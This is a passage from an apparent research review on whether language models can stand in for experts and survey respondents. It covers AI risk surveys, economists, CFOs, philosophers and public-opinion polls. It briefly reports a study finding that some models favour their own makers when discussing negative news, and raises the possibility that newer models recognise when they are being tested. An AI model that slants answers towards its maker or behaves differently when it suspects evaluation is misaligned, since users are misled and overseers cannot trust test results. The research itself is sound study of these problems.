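The institute's forecasters also disagreed about how societies would react. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Forecasters who are sceptical about the worst case can still be concerned about lesser ones. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%. A persona described only as "sceptical about AI risk" would probably not reproduce both the scepticism and the concern.

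Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on AI or study it at graduate level to find the beliefs behind experts' estimates of existential risk. Field describes two clusters of opinion. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

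The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Overall, 63% of participants had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Field infers that safety researchers should explain their concepts better.

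That may be right, but the causation could also run the other way, since people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to learn its vocabulary. The sample is also weak. Only 10% of the people Field contacted took part, and about a tenth of the participants were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field belonged to.

The two clusters are tendencies, and many people fit neither. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These participants may think the risks are real but exaggerated. That view is coherent, but a panel with one "tool" persona and one "agent" persona would leave it out.

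### Do models lean towards AI?

Some audits suggest that language models are biased in AI's favour. In the most direct comparison with people, Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa (2025), in *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis*, gave a 39-question survey about artificial general intelligence to seven models, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is more positive, the models' averages ranged from 3.32 to 4.12, while three groups of people averaged 2.97. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

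Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 newer models on questions with checkable answers. The models estimated salaries for AI jobs and closely matched jobs outside AI, and the team compared the estimates with official American records. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the predicted salary by about 10%, while the real difference between the matched jobs was 2.7%. The models also overestimated the number of degrees and certificates that AI programmes award, by about 28% more than for neighbouring computing programmes.

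The same models recommended AI in three quarters of their lists of advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups, usually ranking it first. Trabelsi and colleagues recognise that this might be good advice, so they treat the result only as a measure of AI's prominence.

These results don't show that models play down the dangers of AI, because a model that exaggerates AI's importance could exaggerate the benefits, the risks or both. A respondent can also feel positive about AI and think there is a 10% chance of disaster, as many of the researchers in the 2023 survey did. The salary results are more worrying for a simulated panel because they suggest that merely mentioning AI can shift a model's estimate. Such a bias would do the most damage on questions about how much AI would change something, and a risk model includes many of these.

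Models also have some tendency to defend the companies that made them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models then scored how favourable each response was. The paper defines partiality as how much more favourable a company's models were to it than one would expect from how they treated other companies and how other models treated it. A model that always defended its maker and always condemned the rest would have a partiality of 1.

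| Company | Partiality |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 |
| Anthropic | 0.05 |
| OpenAI | 0.04 |

There was no evidence of partiality in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. At each of the four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest and most capable model was the least partial. That might be progress, or the newer models might be better at recognising that they are being tested.

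These effects are small and shouldn't matter much for a question about AI in general. They could matter if a simulated panel had to judge whether one company's safety measures were adequate. An analyst should then avoid that company's own model, or at least compare it with others. In one of Finke and Casper's examples, chosen because it was extreme, a DeepSeek model was given a report that DeepSeek had improperly harvested OpenAI's data. It answered that the allegation alone was no reason to regulate the company more. No published audit seems to have tested whether models favour or oppose AI regulation in general.

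### Giving concern and scepticism a persona

An analyst could try to add the views missing from a panel by writing personas for them, such as a safety researcher who thinks disaster is likely and an engineer who thinks the idea is absurd. But the persona's answer might drift towards the model's default, so that a researcher who should answer 50% answers 15%. Or the model might play a stereotype, such as a prophet of doom or a reckless enthusiast, whom other panellists and readers could easily dismiss.

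No published study appears to have compared personas of this kind with real people who hold those views, so the evidence is indirect. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) also warns about the stereotyping of demographic groups. This stereotyping could easily extend to people who worry about AI, because they are a recognisable type in news stories and online arguments.

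New figures from Suchecki and Florès suggest that a simulated persona would answer more like the typical person with its profile than like the individual it is based on. They estimated the average answer for people with each respondent's profile. Real people's answers correlated with that average at 0.44, while Gemini's simulated answers correlated with it at 0.59 and GPT-5-mini's at 0.55. The simulated answers correlated with the actual person's answers at only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. If the same holds for AI experts, simulations of ten different safety researchers would all answer much like the typical safety researcher.

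Adding more detail to the personas may not help. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from two open-weight models with American responses to the World Values Survey. Giving personas several demographic attributes did not clearly improve the match overall and often made it worse. It also shifted errors from one subgroup to another, so a panel's average could look accurate while the panel represented a minority less accurately. *MillStone* (2025) cites research in which models prompted to take a cultural perspective answered erratically compared with people.

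Field's survey could serve as a first test for caricature, because some of its results run against the stereotypes. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, and industry professionals averaged 3.57. Most models would probably get that gap right. The averages were much closer on whether advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself (3.71 for safety researchers and 3.36 for industry professionals), and a model relying on stereotypes would probably exaggerate the difference. It would probably also reverse the result on whether safety work often slows progress and wastes time, a claim that industry professionals disagreed with slightly more than safety researchers did (1.86 against 2.14). The survey included so few safety researchers that a larger one should confirm these figures before they are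 used as a test.

Many of Field's least concerned participants didn't know the basic concepts of AI safety, whereas any recent base model can explain instrumental convergence. A model simulating a sceptic must therefore either answer as if it had never encountered the arguments for AI risk or reject arguments that many real sceptics have never heard. In the second case, its reasons might be better than those of real sceptics, which could be useful for estimating a risk, but they would misrepresent why people in the field aren't worried.

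A persona's views can be left out of the final result even when it argues them well. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), simulated delegates debated and drafted constitutions, and one of them, the Hegemon, played an adversary. It expressed its views in the debate, but the final text didn't include them, and in some cases it agreed with everyone. A human convention might also have outvoted such a delegate, and rightly, because a constitution is supposed to be a compromise, but a report on expert opinion should record the dissent.

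Finally, the analyst who writes the personas for a simulated panel also decides how many of them hold each view, whereas Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers to find the share who were strongly concerned. If four personas answer 2% and one answers 50%, the mean is 11.6%. Replacing one of the four with a second persona who answers 50% raises the mean to 21.2% without any new evidence about AI or researchers' views. Setting the shares properly would require a survey of real researchers.

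## Simulated economists, finance chiefs, philosophers and security staff

No published study has compared simulated AI researchers with the particular people they imitate, but six studies have made this comparison for economists, professional forecasters, finance chiefs, philosophers, security staff and software developers. The real answers are on record in each case, so we can see which features of expert opinion a model reproduces and which it loses.

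### Typical answers and strong ones

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly asks leading academic economists whether they agree with propositions on topics such as trade, taxes and interest rates. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) took 45,983 answers from 179 of these economists to 885 propositions and put the same propositions to 15 models from five companies. Every model got the same prompt, which assigned no individual persona and told it to answer as an expert academic economist on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

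The models' answers matched the economists' most common answer between 45% (Grok 4.1) and 65% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) of the time. The economists themselves gave that answer 52% of the time on average, less often than 13 of the 15 models did.

The models almost never agreed strongly, though. "Strongly agree" made up 13.1% of the economists' responses, or 16% excluding abstentions, and 0.1% of the models'. The models seem to have mostly chosen plain "agree" instead, which made up 60% of their responses and 33% of the economists'. Strong disagreement was about equally rare in both groups (2.7% and 3.1%), so the models did not avoid all strong answers.

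The models also agreed with each other more than the economists did. Two models gave the same answer 69% of the time, compared with 39% for two economists. This is partly because the prompt described no particular person, which encouraged every model to give the typical economist's answer. But the gap was still about 30 percentage points on the third of propositions that divided economists most, where two models agreed 61% of the time and two economists 31%.

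Models matched the most common answer less often when economists disagreed. Part of this drop is arithmetic, because if the most common answer has only 40% of the votes, anyone, including another economist, is less likely to match it.

All 15 models were less likely to match economists who felt sure of their answers, which is a more worrying result for minority views. The chance of a match fell by an average of 1.85 percentage points for each extra point of confidence on a ten-point scale. Gürdal and Torul think this is because the most confident economists often hold minority positions. It may also be because confident people choose "strongly agree" more often, which the models hardly ever do.

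Gürdal and Torul also checked whether the models' written reasons showed conviction that their stated answers did not. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a sample justification for each possible answer, then measured which sample each model's reasons most resembled. By this measure, 22% of the weight fell on strong agreement. But the answers inferred this way matched the economists' most common answer only 29 to 38% of the time, much less often than the models' stated answers did. The method may be adding noise rather than uncovering what the models "really" think.

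Simulated software developers did not reproduce the survey answers that had surprised the researchers. *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony* (Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos, 2026) compared a survey of 420 Silicon Valley developers about ethics, politics and work with answers simulated by five leading models of late 2025. Each model was asked to produce 420 plausible respondents, and the researchers later dropped DeepSeek because its answers were repetitive. The simulated developers had roughly the right ages, backgrounds and party loyalties. But 74% of the real developers said they would build a feature that restricts people's freedom if their company pressed them to, compared with about 30% of the simulated ones.

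Miklian and colleagues suggest that the models had absorbed public statements about how technology workers ought to behave. This could matter for AI risk, because an analyst may want to know whether employees would refuse to release an unsafe system, and simulated employees might be much more principled than real ones.

The study has serious weaknesses, however. The researchers told at least one model to produce "likely patterns", and most of the models generated their respondents in batches, which encourages them to repeat one typical developer. The paper also contradicts itself on another main result. It reports in one place that no more than half of any model's simulated developers believed a chief executive's values shape products, and in another that at least 75% of every model's developers did. The gap between 74% and 30% needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

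### Camps within a profession

Philosophers are a better test of whether a model can represent rival schools of thought, because they have argued over the same questions for centuries and the PhilPapers survey records where many of them stand. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, collected the public profiles and survey answers of 277 philosophers. The profiles included each person's specialisms, interests and doctoral training. They gave each profile to seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked the models 100 of the survey's questions.

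The real philosophers' answers had 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the simulated ones. On ten questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave every simulated philosopher the same answer. The models did best on questions that philosophers largely agree about, such as whether other people have minds, and worst on immortality, arguments for God's existence, and politics.

The models also overstated how well philosophers' specialisms predict their views. In the full survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. Among the simulated philosophers, the difference averaged 69 points. Four models made philosophers of biology much more likely to believe that personal identity is biological, a link that the survey didn't find. The sample of 277 had fewer than five specialists for these comparisons,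 so the evidence against the models comes mainly from the larger survey. Some stereotypes are accurate. About 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion endorse theism, far more than other philosophers, and GPT-5.1 reproduced this.

Exaggerated differences between camps can hide missing differences within them. For any group divided into camps,

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}}=\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$$

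where the first term on the right is the average variance inside the camps and the second is the variance of the camps' averages. Suppose AI experts form two equal camps that put some risk at 20% and 40% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points inside each. The standard deviation of the whole group is $\sqrt{20^2+10^2}$, or 22.4 points. Now suppose a simulation puts the camps at 8% and 52%, with a standard deviation of only 4 points inside each. The whole group's standard deviation is $\sqrt{4^2+22^2}$, again 22.4, and the overall average is still 30%. An analyst who checked only the average and the spread would approve a panel of caricatures.

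A simulation should also preserve the links between answers to different questions. For instance, philosophers who think the mind is physical tend to be atheists. Shi and Haupt measured the strength of all such links among real and simulated philosophers, and found that the two sets of measurements had a correlation of only 0.04 to 0.16.

This result is weak evidence that the simulation failed, because 81% of the human answers were missing. If they were missing at random, only about ten philosophers would have answered both questions in a typical pair, and a correlation from ten people is mostly noise. Even a perfect simulation would have scored badly on this test. The result about spread is more reliable because each question had around 50 human answers.

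These links matter in risk models too, because each run of SaferAI's ransomware calculation uses a single expert's estimates. If the experts who expect more criminal groups also expect more attacks per group, the worst outcomes become more likely. A simulation could get the average and spread of every parameter right and still miss this link between them.

Shi and Haupt tried to fix the problem by training a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 3,434 real answers, rewarding it for preferring a philosopher's actual position to the opposite one. The overall pattern of links between answers became more realistic, but the variance of the answers fell by about a third, and on 15 questions the model gave every philosopher the same answer. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work on the general public that found neither personas nor fine-tuning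 reproduced the links between people's answers.

Models can produce strong disagreement when they play famous people. Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 argue as the economists Daron Acemoglu, John Cochrane and Emmanuel Saez. The simulated Cochrane and Saez were at least three steps apart on the five-point scale for 24% of the propositions. But Gürdal and Torul used these personas as reference points for placing the models and didn't test them against the real economists' votes, so the personas may be accurate or may be more extreme than the people they imitate.

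The landmarks also gave conflicting results on which camp the models favour. Most models' votes matched those of economists at market-oriented institutions slightly more often than those of economists at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. But on the propositions that divided the simulated Acemoglu from the simulated Cochrane, 14 of the 15 models gave written reasons closer to Acemoglu's. An audit of whether models side with worried or sceptical AI researchers could easily find a similar conflict between the models' answers and their arguments.

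### What a person's earlier answers add

The most detailed test of individual simulation concerns chief financial officers (CFOs). Every quarter, Duke University and two regional Federal Reserve Banks ask CFOs how optimistic they are about the American economy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 predict 6,075 of these answers from 2002 to 2025. The prompt included the CFO's name and company details, up to 12 of the person's earlier answers, and an instruction to ignore all information after a given date. The model could also search the web.

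To find out which information mattered, the team predicted the same 3,594 answers with different parts of the prompt removed.

| Information in the prompt | Share of variation in answers explained |
|---|---|
| Company profile | 9.5% |
| Web search | 9.5% |
| Company profile and web search | 9.6% |
| Earlier answers | 30.8% |
| Earlier answers and company profile | 35.7% |
| All three | 37.5% |

A person's job and employer are weak predictors of how optimistic that person is, and a web search adds almost nothing. The person's earlier answers are three times as informative. In the full set, the predictions explained 10% of the variation among people with no earlier answers, 33% among those with one to three, and 49% among those with more.

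The model's prediction helped to explain a CFO's new answer even after Graham and colleagues controlled for the last one, so the model wasn't just repeating that answer. The prediction still helped, but only about half as much, when they measured how far each CFO departed from his or her usual level and removed changes that affected everyone that quarter. A weighted average of all the earlier answers would be a harder baseline to beat, and it takes much less computing than a language model.

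Earlier answers also restored most of the disagreement. The standard deviation of the simulated answers in a given quarter was only 26% of the human figure for first-time respondents, but 90% for people who had answered before.

The low figure for newcomers isn't necessarily a fault in the predictions. When a forecaster knows little about a group of people, its best guesses about them should be close together. If the available information explains a share $R^2$ of the variation in their answers, the best linear predictions satisfy

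$$\frac{\text{SD of predictions}}{\text{SD of real answers}}=\sqrt{R^2}$$

With 10% explained, the predictions should have about 32% of the human spread, close to the 26% that the team observed. The comparison is rough because the 10% includes changes over time and the 26% doesn't. With 37.5% explained, the predictions should have 61% of the human spread. Those for people with a history had 90%, so GPT-5.4 spread its predictions out more than its information justified.

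Predicting each person as accurately as possible therefore won't produce a realistic crowd, because a set of best guesses will always be too uniform. An analyst could instead ask the model for the range of answers each person might give, then draw one of them at random for each person. This would make the individual predictions less accurate but could restore the missing disagreement.

Public-opinion studies give some support to this explanation. Simulated answers varied less than people's on every question in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026). But in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), language models kept about 84% of the human variance, compared with about 72% for a random forest, an ordinary statistical method.

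In the finance study, GPT-5.4 also predicted how much each CFO expected the company's revenue to grow over the next year, but these predictions explained only 7% of the variation in the CFOs' answers. For CFOs who had answered before, the prediction and the previous answer together explained 10%. Estimates in a risk model are more like revenue forecasts than optimism scores, so a personal history may help less with them.

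For *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) surveyed six people who work in security operations centres, where teams watch an organisation's networks for attacks. Six models, mostly older ones such as GPT-4 and small versions of Llama, imitated each person ten times from details such as role, sector and size of organisation. The models' answers had little in common with the real ones, which suggests that such details reveal little about how a person will answer.

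These models also rarely agreed with one another, unlike the simulated economists, probably because of the questions. Many were about the respondent's own workplace, such as how many alerts arrive each day and what kinds of AI the team uses. A job title doesn't reveal those details, so the models' answers were guesses, and they differed. Propositions in economics often have a textbook answer that was in every model's training data.

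Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that simulated staff give more central and less varied answers than real ones. For individuals, the researchers base this conclusion largely on their own reading of the answers, and six people are too few to establish it. A second test, based on published results from 20 practitioners, contradicts the conclusion in one respect, since the models put too much weight on options that few people had chosen.

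In a third test, based on an annual industry survey from 2017 to 2025, the simulated answers barely followed the changes in the real ones, even for years covered by the models' training. The simulated CFOs' average optimism, by contrast, moved more from quarter to quarter than the real average did, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points against 6.7. The security models had no access to new information, while GPT-5.4, which simulated the CFOs, had a web search and a date. A simulated panel on AI risk would need to shift its answers more than the security models did and less than the simulated CFOs did, because the evidence changes quickly but experts may be slow to change their minds.

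### Better forecasts, worse portraits

Of these groups, only the simulated professional forecasters were often more accurate than the people they simulated. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks about 40 professional forecasters each quarter to predict American growth, inflation, unemployment and other figures. It publishes most of the participants' names and all their forecasts, but not who made which forecast. For *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025), Hansen, Horton and colleagues looked up the participants' jobs, employers and education and had GPT-4o mini answer as each of them for every quarter from 1999 to 2023. The prompts included the economic data available at the time and the median forecasts from past surveys.

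The simulated forecasts of growth and unemployment were more accurate than the human ones in 63 to 81% of the surveys. Some improvements were small, such as for the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills a year ahead, where the average error was 1.15 percentage points for the simulated forecasts and 1.21 for the human ones. Neither group was clearly better at forecasting the current quarter.

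The personas contributed little to this success. Removing them raised the errors for growth by 4 to 15%. When Hansen and colleagues also removed the current data, the errors were 8 to 37% higher than with the full prompt, and when they removed the past human medians too, 53 to 757% higher. So the simulated panel depended heavily on a real panel's answers to the same questions a few months earlier.

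It may also have depended on hindsight. GPT-4o mini's training data covered most or all of the period it was forecasting, and a model trained on accounts of the 2008 financial crisis can't discard that information when told to. Hansen and colleagues instructed the model to ignore later events. They also tested its memory by asking it to recall the true figures, and its errors for growth were 38 times as large as those in its forecasts for the current quarter.

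This test rules out word-for-word recall of the statistics, but not vaguer knowledge, such as the fact that the American economy was in a deep recession in 2009. The Treasury bill forecasts look suspicious for this reason. After the crisis, when rates were close to zero, the human forecasters expected them to rise within a year. The simulated forecasters expected them to stay near zero until the increases began in 2015, which is what happened. Hindsight would produce this pattern, but so would projecting the latest figure forward.

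Data from 2024 tested the simulated forecasters on events after the model's training ended. The human median was often more accurate than the simulated one, while the best simulated forecaster generally beat the best human. But the data covered only four quarters, and a forecaster picked as the best afterwards may simply have been lucky. The simulated forecasters' advantage over humans therefore remains unproven for events that the model could not have read about.

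A study of fidelity can mislead if the model has seen the experts' answers, and a study of accuracy can mislead if it has seen the outcomes. The finance study is well protected against the first problem because Duke has never published individual CFOs' answers and its contract keeps them out of OpenAI's training data. The economists' votes are public, so models may have seen them in training. Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors on these votes jumped by about a fifth of a step on the five-point scale just after its training cutoff, which suggests that it had relied partly on memory. Claude 3 Haiku's errors showed no such jump. Both models are old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

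The Treasury bill forecasts also show that a simulated panel can be accurate without being faithful to the experts it simulates. The simulated panel would have given an investor better interest rate forecasts than the real economists, but it would have misled a central banker who wanted to know what economists expected, because it didn't forecast the rise that they did. Expectations matter even when they're wrong, because people borrow, invest and hire based on them. Graham and colleagues therefore judge GPT-5.4 only by whether it predicts what a CFO will say, even if the CFO is wrong about the economy.

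A faithful simulation of AI researchers would likewise have to share their mistakes. Gürdal and Torul call a model accurate when it matches the most common answer among economists, but such a match isn't evidence that the answer is true.

### How closely these cases resemble AI risk

The six groups differ from AI researchers in how divided they are, whether events ever settle their questions, and how much a model can learn about each person.

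| Group | Disagreement among the real experts | Can events settle the question? | What the models knew about each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | Two economists give the same answer 39% of the time | Rarely | Nothing |
| Forecasters | Varies by quarter and question | Yes, within about a year | Career and education |
| CFOs | Standard deviation of 16.5 points out of 100 | No for optimism, yes for revenue | Company profile, often earlier answers |
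| Philosophers | Deep on some questions, slight on others | No | Specialisms and education |
| Security staff | Wide, but only six people | Often, by checking the workplace | Role, sector, type of organisation |
| Developers | Divided on ethics | Partly, by watching what they do | Nothing |

Of these groups, the forecasters resemble AI risk experts least. They learn every quarter how accurate their forecasts were, and the model simulating them could start from a recent human median. The AI questions most like theirs are short-term ones with clear answers, such as the benchmark scores that Lorenz and Fritz's panels predicted well. Success on such questions gives no reason to trust simulated estimates of the chance of human extinction.

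Philosophers are probably the closest match to AI experts. Their views aren't tested against outcomes, they belong to recognisable schools, and a model's training data contains far more about those schools than about most of their members. Simulated philosophers' views varied too little and matched their specialisms too closely. In a simulated AI panel with the same faults, safety researchers would all be alarmed and industry engineers would all be relaxed. AI researchers may be even harder to simulate, because their field changes faster and their answers are probabilities instead of a choice among a few named positions. Their estimates of extinction risk in Grace and colleagues' survey also varied more than the CFOs' optimism scores.

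Better information about each AI expert may not help as much as it did in the finance study, where the earlier answers that helped so much were to the same question, often from the same year. Grace and colleagues' participants each answered one version of the extinction question once. Their views on related matters, such as when AI will match human abilities, may be less informative than a CFO's score from last quarter.

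The MIT Delphi study could provide a better test, since 214 people took part in all three rounds. The task would be to predict how a person rated one risk, such as cyberattacks, from that person's ratings of the others. Predicting someone's final answer from their previous answer would be too easy, because people may hardly change their minds in a month. If the predictions beat a simple statistical model and preserved the spread of views, digital twins of the panellists could reasonably answer some questions that the organisers had no time to ask.

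Some AI experts have also published long essays about their views, which might substitute for a history of survey answers. The web searches in the finance study give reason not to expect much from this, although CFOs rarely discuss their general optimism in public, while some AI researchers write about their views often. Even if the essays help, they will help most with people who write a lot about their views. A researcher who is deeply worried about AI but has published only technical papers would be like a first-time CFO, and the model would probably give that person an answer close to everyone else's.

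## Simulated respondents in public opinion surveys

Researchers have tested simulated members of the public far more often than simulated experts. The method is the same, but large surveys of the public already exist to compare the results with.

On 30 September 2026, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau et al., 2026), which compared surveys answered by digital twins with high-quality polls of real people. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Another chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

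Pew has a stake in the result. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, states that real people answer all its surveys and that it doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion. But academic researchers without that stake have found similar results.

### Totals and subgroups

Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, has an even clearer interest, though its studies do report some success with simulated samples. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, simulated samples in the firm's first study came within four percentage points of the real totals on frequently asked political questions. The errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest ones. The firm then tried to build the best simulation it could. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that this version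 could recover the broad pattern of partisan opinion on a narrow set of prominent political questions, but still failed on almost everything else and within subgroups.

Elections provide a test that a model can't pass by reproducing old polls. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that in 14 Senate races in 2026, simulated data missed the margin between the two main parties by 8.3 points, while polling averages from the same day missed by 6.4. Fourteen races are too few to conclude much from a gap that size. Party loyalties also change slowly, so a model can get fairly close to a state's result without new information about its voters.

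Simulated samples may do better with consumer products. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive of 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had rated ideas for personal-care products. The simulated shoppers reached about 90% of the reliability of a human survey. Nobody checked whether people then bought the products, but a company choosing among ten ideas mostly needs to know which ones are popular, rather than who dislikes them and why.

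Simulations have the most trouble with subgroups. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models' answers with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health to technology use. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than the survey's average answer applied to every group. They were least accurate for disadvantaged groups, such as people with low incomes, less education or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

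The average is a hard baseline to beat because it comes from the real survey, which anyone relying on a simulation wouldn't have. A model could do worse than the average by getting the overall level of support wrong, even if it predicted the differences between groups exactly. However, Ratto also found that the models rarely reproduced which groups differed most.

The errors also vary in direction. Pew's twins tended to exaggerate the differences between groups. The models in Ratto's study exaggerated them on some topics and understated them on others, and sometimes two models misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. An analyst therefore can't fix the results with a standard correction, such as moving every group closer to the average.

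### How a minority disappears

Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy and 40% opposes it. In a simulation of that group, 98% support it and 2% oppose it. The simulation has the majority right but has almost eliminated the minority. One measure of this homogenisation is the variation ratio, the share of people who don't give the most common answer:

$$VR=1-p_{\max}$$

It is 0.40 for the real group and 0.02 for the simulated one.

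In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) applied this measure to two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. One was about when the law should permit abortion and the other about what to do with unauthorised immigrants. They sorted the respondents into 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion, and wrote a persona for each group. They used the probability a model assigned to each answer instead of collecting individual replies, so their results don't depend on how randomly the model picks its words. The table shows the share of groups in which more than 95% gave the same answer.

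| | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | Close to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | Close to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | Close to 100% |

The figures for real respondents probably overstate how much the members of these groups agree. About 6,500 respondents in 395 groups is an average of 16 per group, and many groups must have been smaller. A group of 16 can pass the 95% mark only if everyone gives the same answer, and a group of one always passes it. With more respondents, fewer real groups would look unanimous, and the gap between people and models would be wider.

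A common way of scoring simulations rewards this fault. Suppose the score is how often a simulated respondent gives the same answer as a randomly chosen real person from the same group. If a share $p$ of real people and a share $q$ of simulated ones support the policy, the chance of a match is

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

When $p$ is 0.6, a perfectly faithful simulation scores 0.52. The one with a 98/2 split scores about 0.60, almost as high as a simulation that always gives the majority's answer, which gets the maximum score.

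Li, Li and Qiu's data show the same pattern. With groups weighted by size, GPT-4 scored 0.49 on abortion and 0.55 on immigration, while an exact copy of the real distribution would have scored only 0.44 and 0.45. If a study reports only a match rate, the simulation with the fewest dissenters could easily look the most accurate.

Homogenisation can also leave the national total unchanged. Suppose one group supports a policy by 60 to 40 and another group of equal size opposes it by 60 to 40. If the simulation turns these splits into 98 to 2 each way, the overall result is still even, but the difference between the groups grows from 20 points to 96. This would produce both patterns that Pew found, exaggerated group differences and nearly universal answers. If both groups had leaned the same way, the total would have been wrong by 38 points.

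### Right totals, wrong people

Simulated respondents can match the real split on every survey question but still combine answers in ways that real people don't. Suppose half a population wants both higher taxes and looser immigration rules, and the other half wants neither. If simulated respondents answer each question independently, with a 50% chance of saying yes, about half of them will want one policy but not the other, which is a view nobody in the real population holds.

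Kumagae and Kaneko, in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this problem with 100 questions from each of two American surveys. They treated each person's 100 answers as a point and calculated how far real people were from the nearest simulated person. Their respondent coverage gap is

$$\text{RCG}=\frac{d_{95}(\text{real}\to\text{simulated})}{d_{95}(\text{real}\to\text{other real})}$$

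where $d_{95}$ is the distance within which 95% of real people find their nearest match. A value of 1 means that the simulated sample covers the population as well as another sample of real people would, and higher values are worse.

| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model that links pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
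| Random answers with the right totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

All six language models did worse than random answers with the right totals. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted the statistical methods to the people they were tested against, while the language models saw only a few traits and up to three earlier answers. When the researchers adjusted the models' answers to match the right totals, all six beat the random answers. The models' answers therefore capture something about which opinions go together, but they still did worse than a fairly simple statistical model.

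Some models, including Llama 3.3 70B, simulated people who resembled typical respondents but none who matched the unusual ones. Others, including GPT-5.4 nano, simulated people on the election survey who were unlike anyone in the real sample. Generating more respondents narrowed the gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones on the World Values Survey, the three models tested still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13.

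Simulated people's opinions on different questions can also be too closely related. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, another long-running American study, on 52 attitude questions. A single underlying dimension, similar to a left-to-right scale, accounted for much more of the variation in answers among the simulated people than among the real respondents. The simulations also overstated how far demographic traits explain the links between people's opinions.

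An analyst who looked only at averages could miss all of this. *Synthetic replacements for human survey data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) reported an early test in which ChatGPT's average answers looked very similar to those of real Americans. But researchers using the simulated data to study how people's backgrounds relate to their opinions would often have reached the wrong conclusions.

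### Why the answers bunch together

Li, Li and Qiu blame the way developers train models. If training rewards a model for matching a user's opinion but gives it no information about that user, the model scores best by giving the most common answer every time. They call this the accuracy-optimisation hypothesis.

The hypothesis fits some stages of training better than others. Developers first train a model to predict text, and penalise it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to each word that came next. If 60% of the relevant text supports a policy and the model gives that view a probability of $q$, the average penalty is

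$$-0.6\ln q-0.4\ln(1-q)$$

This penalty is smallest when $q$ is 0.6, where it is 0.67. For a model that answered 98/2, it would be 1.58. Text prediction should therefore teach a model the real split if the text reflects it. The pressure to give one answer more likely comes later, when developers train the model to produce replies that people prefer. All four models in Li, Li and Qiu's study had been through this later training, so we can't tell from their results which stage is responsible.

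In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku and colleagues tried to isolate one part of the later training by comparing three open-weight models with versions modified to remove their tendency to refuse requests. The effects varied greatly between model families. This is only a partial test, because the modified models still have the rest of their training to give answers people like.

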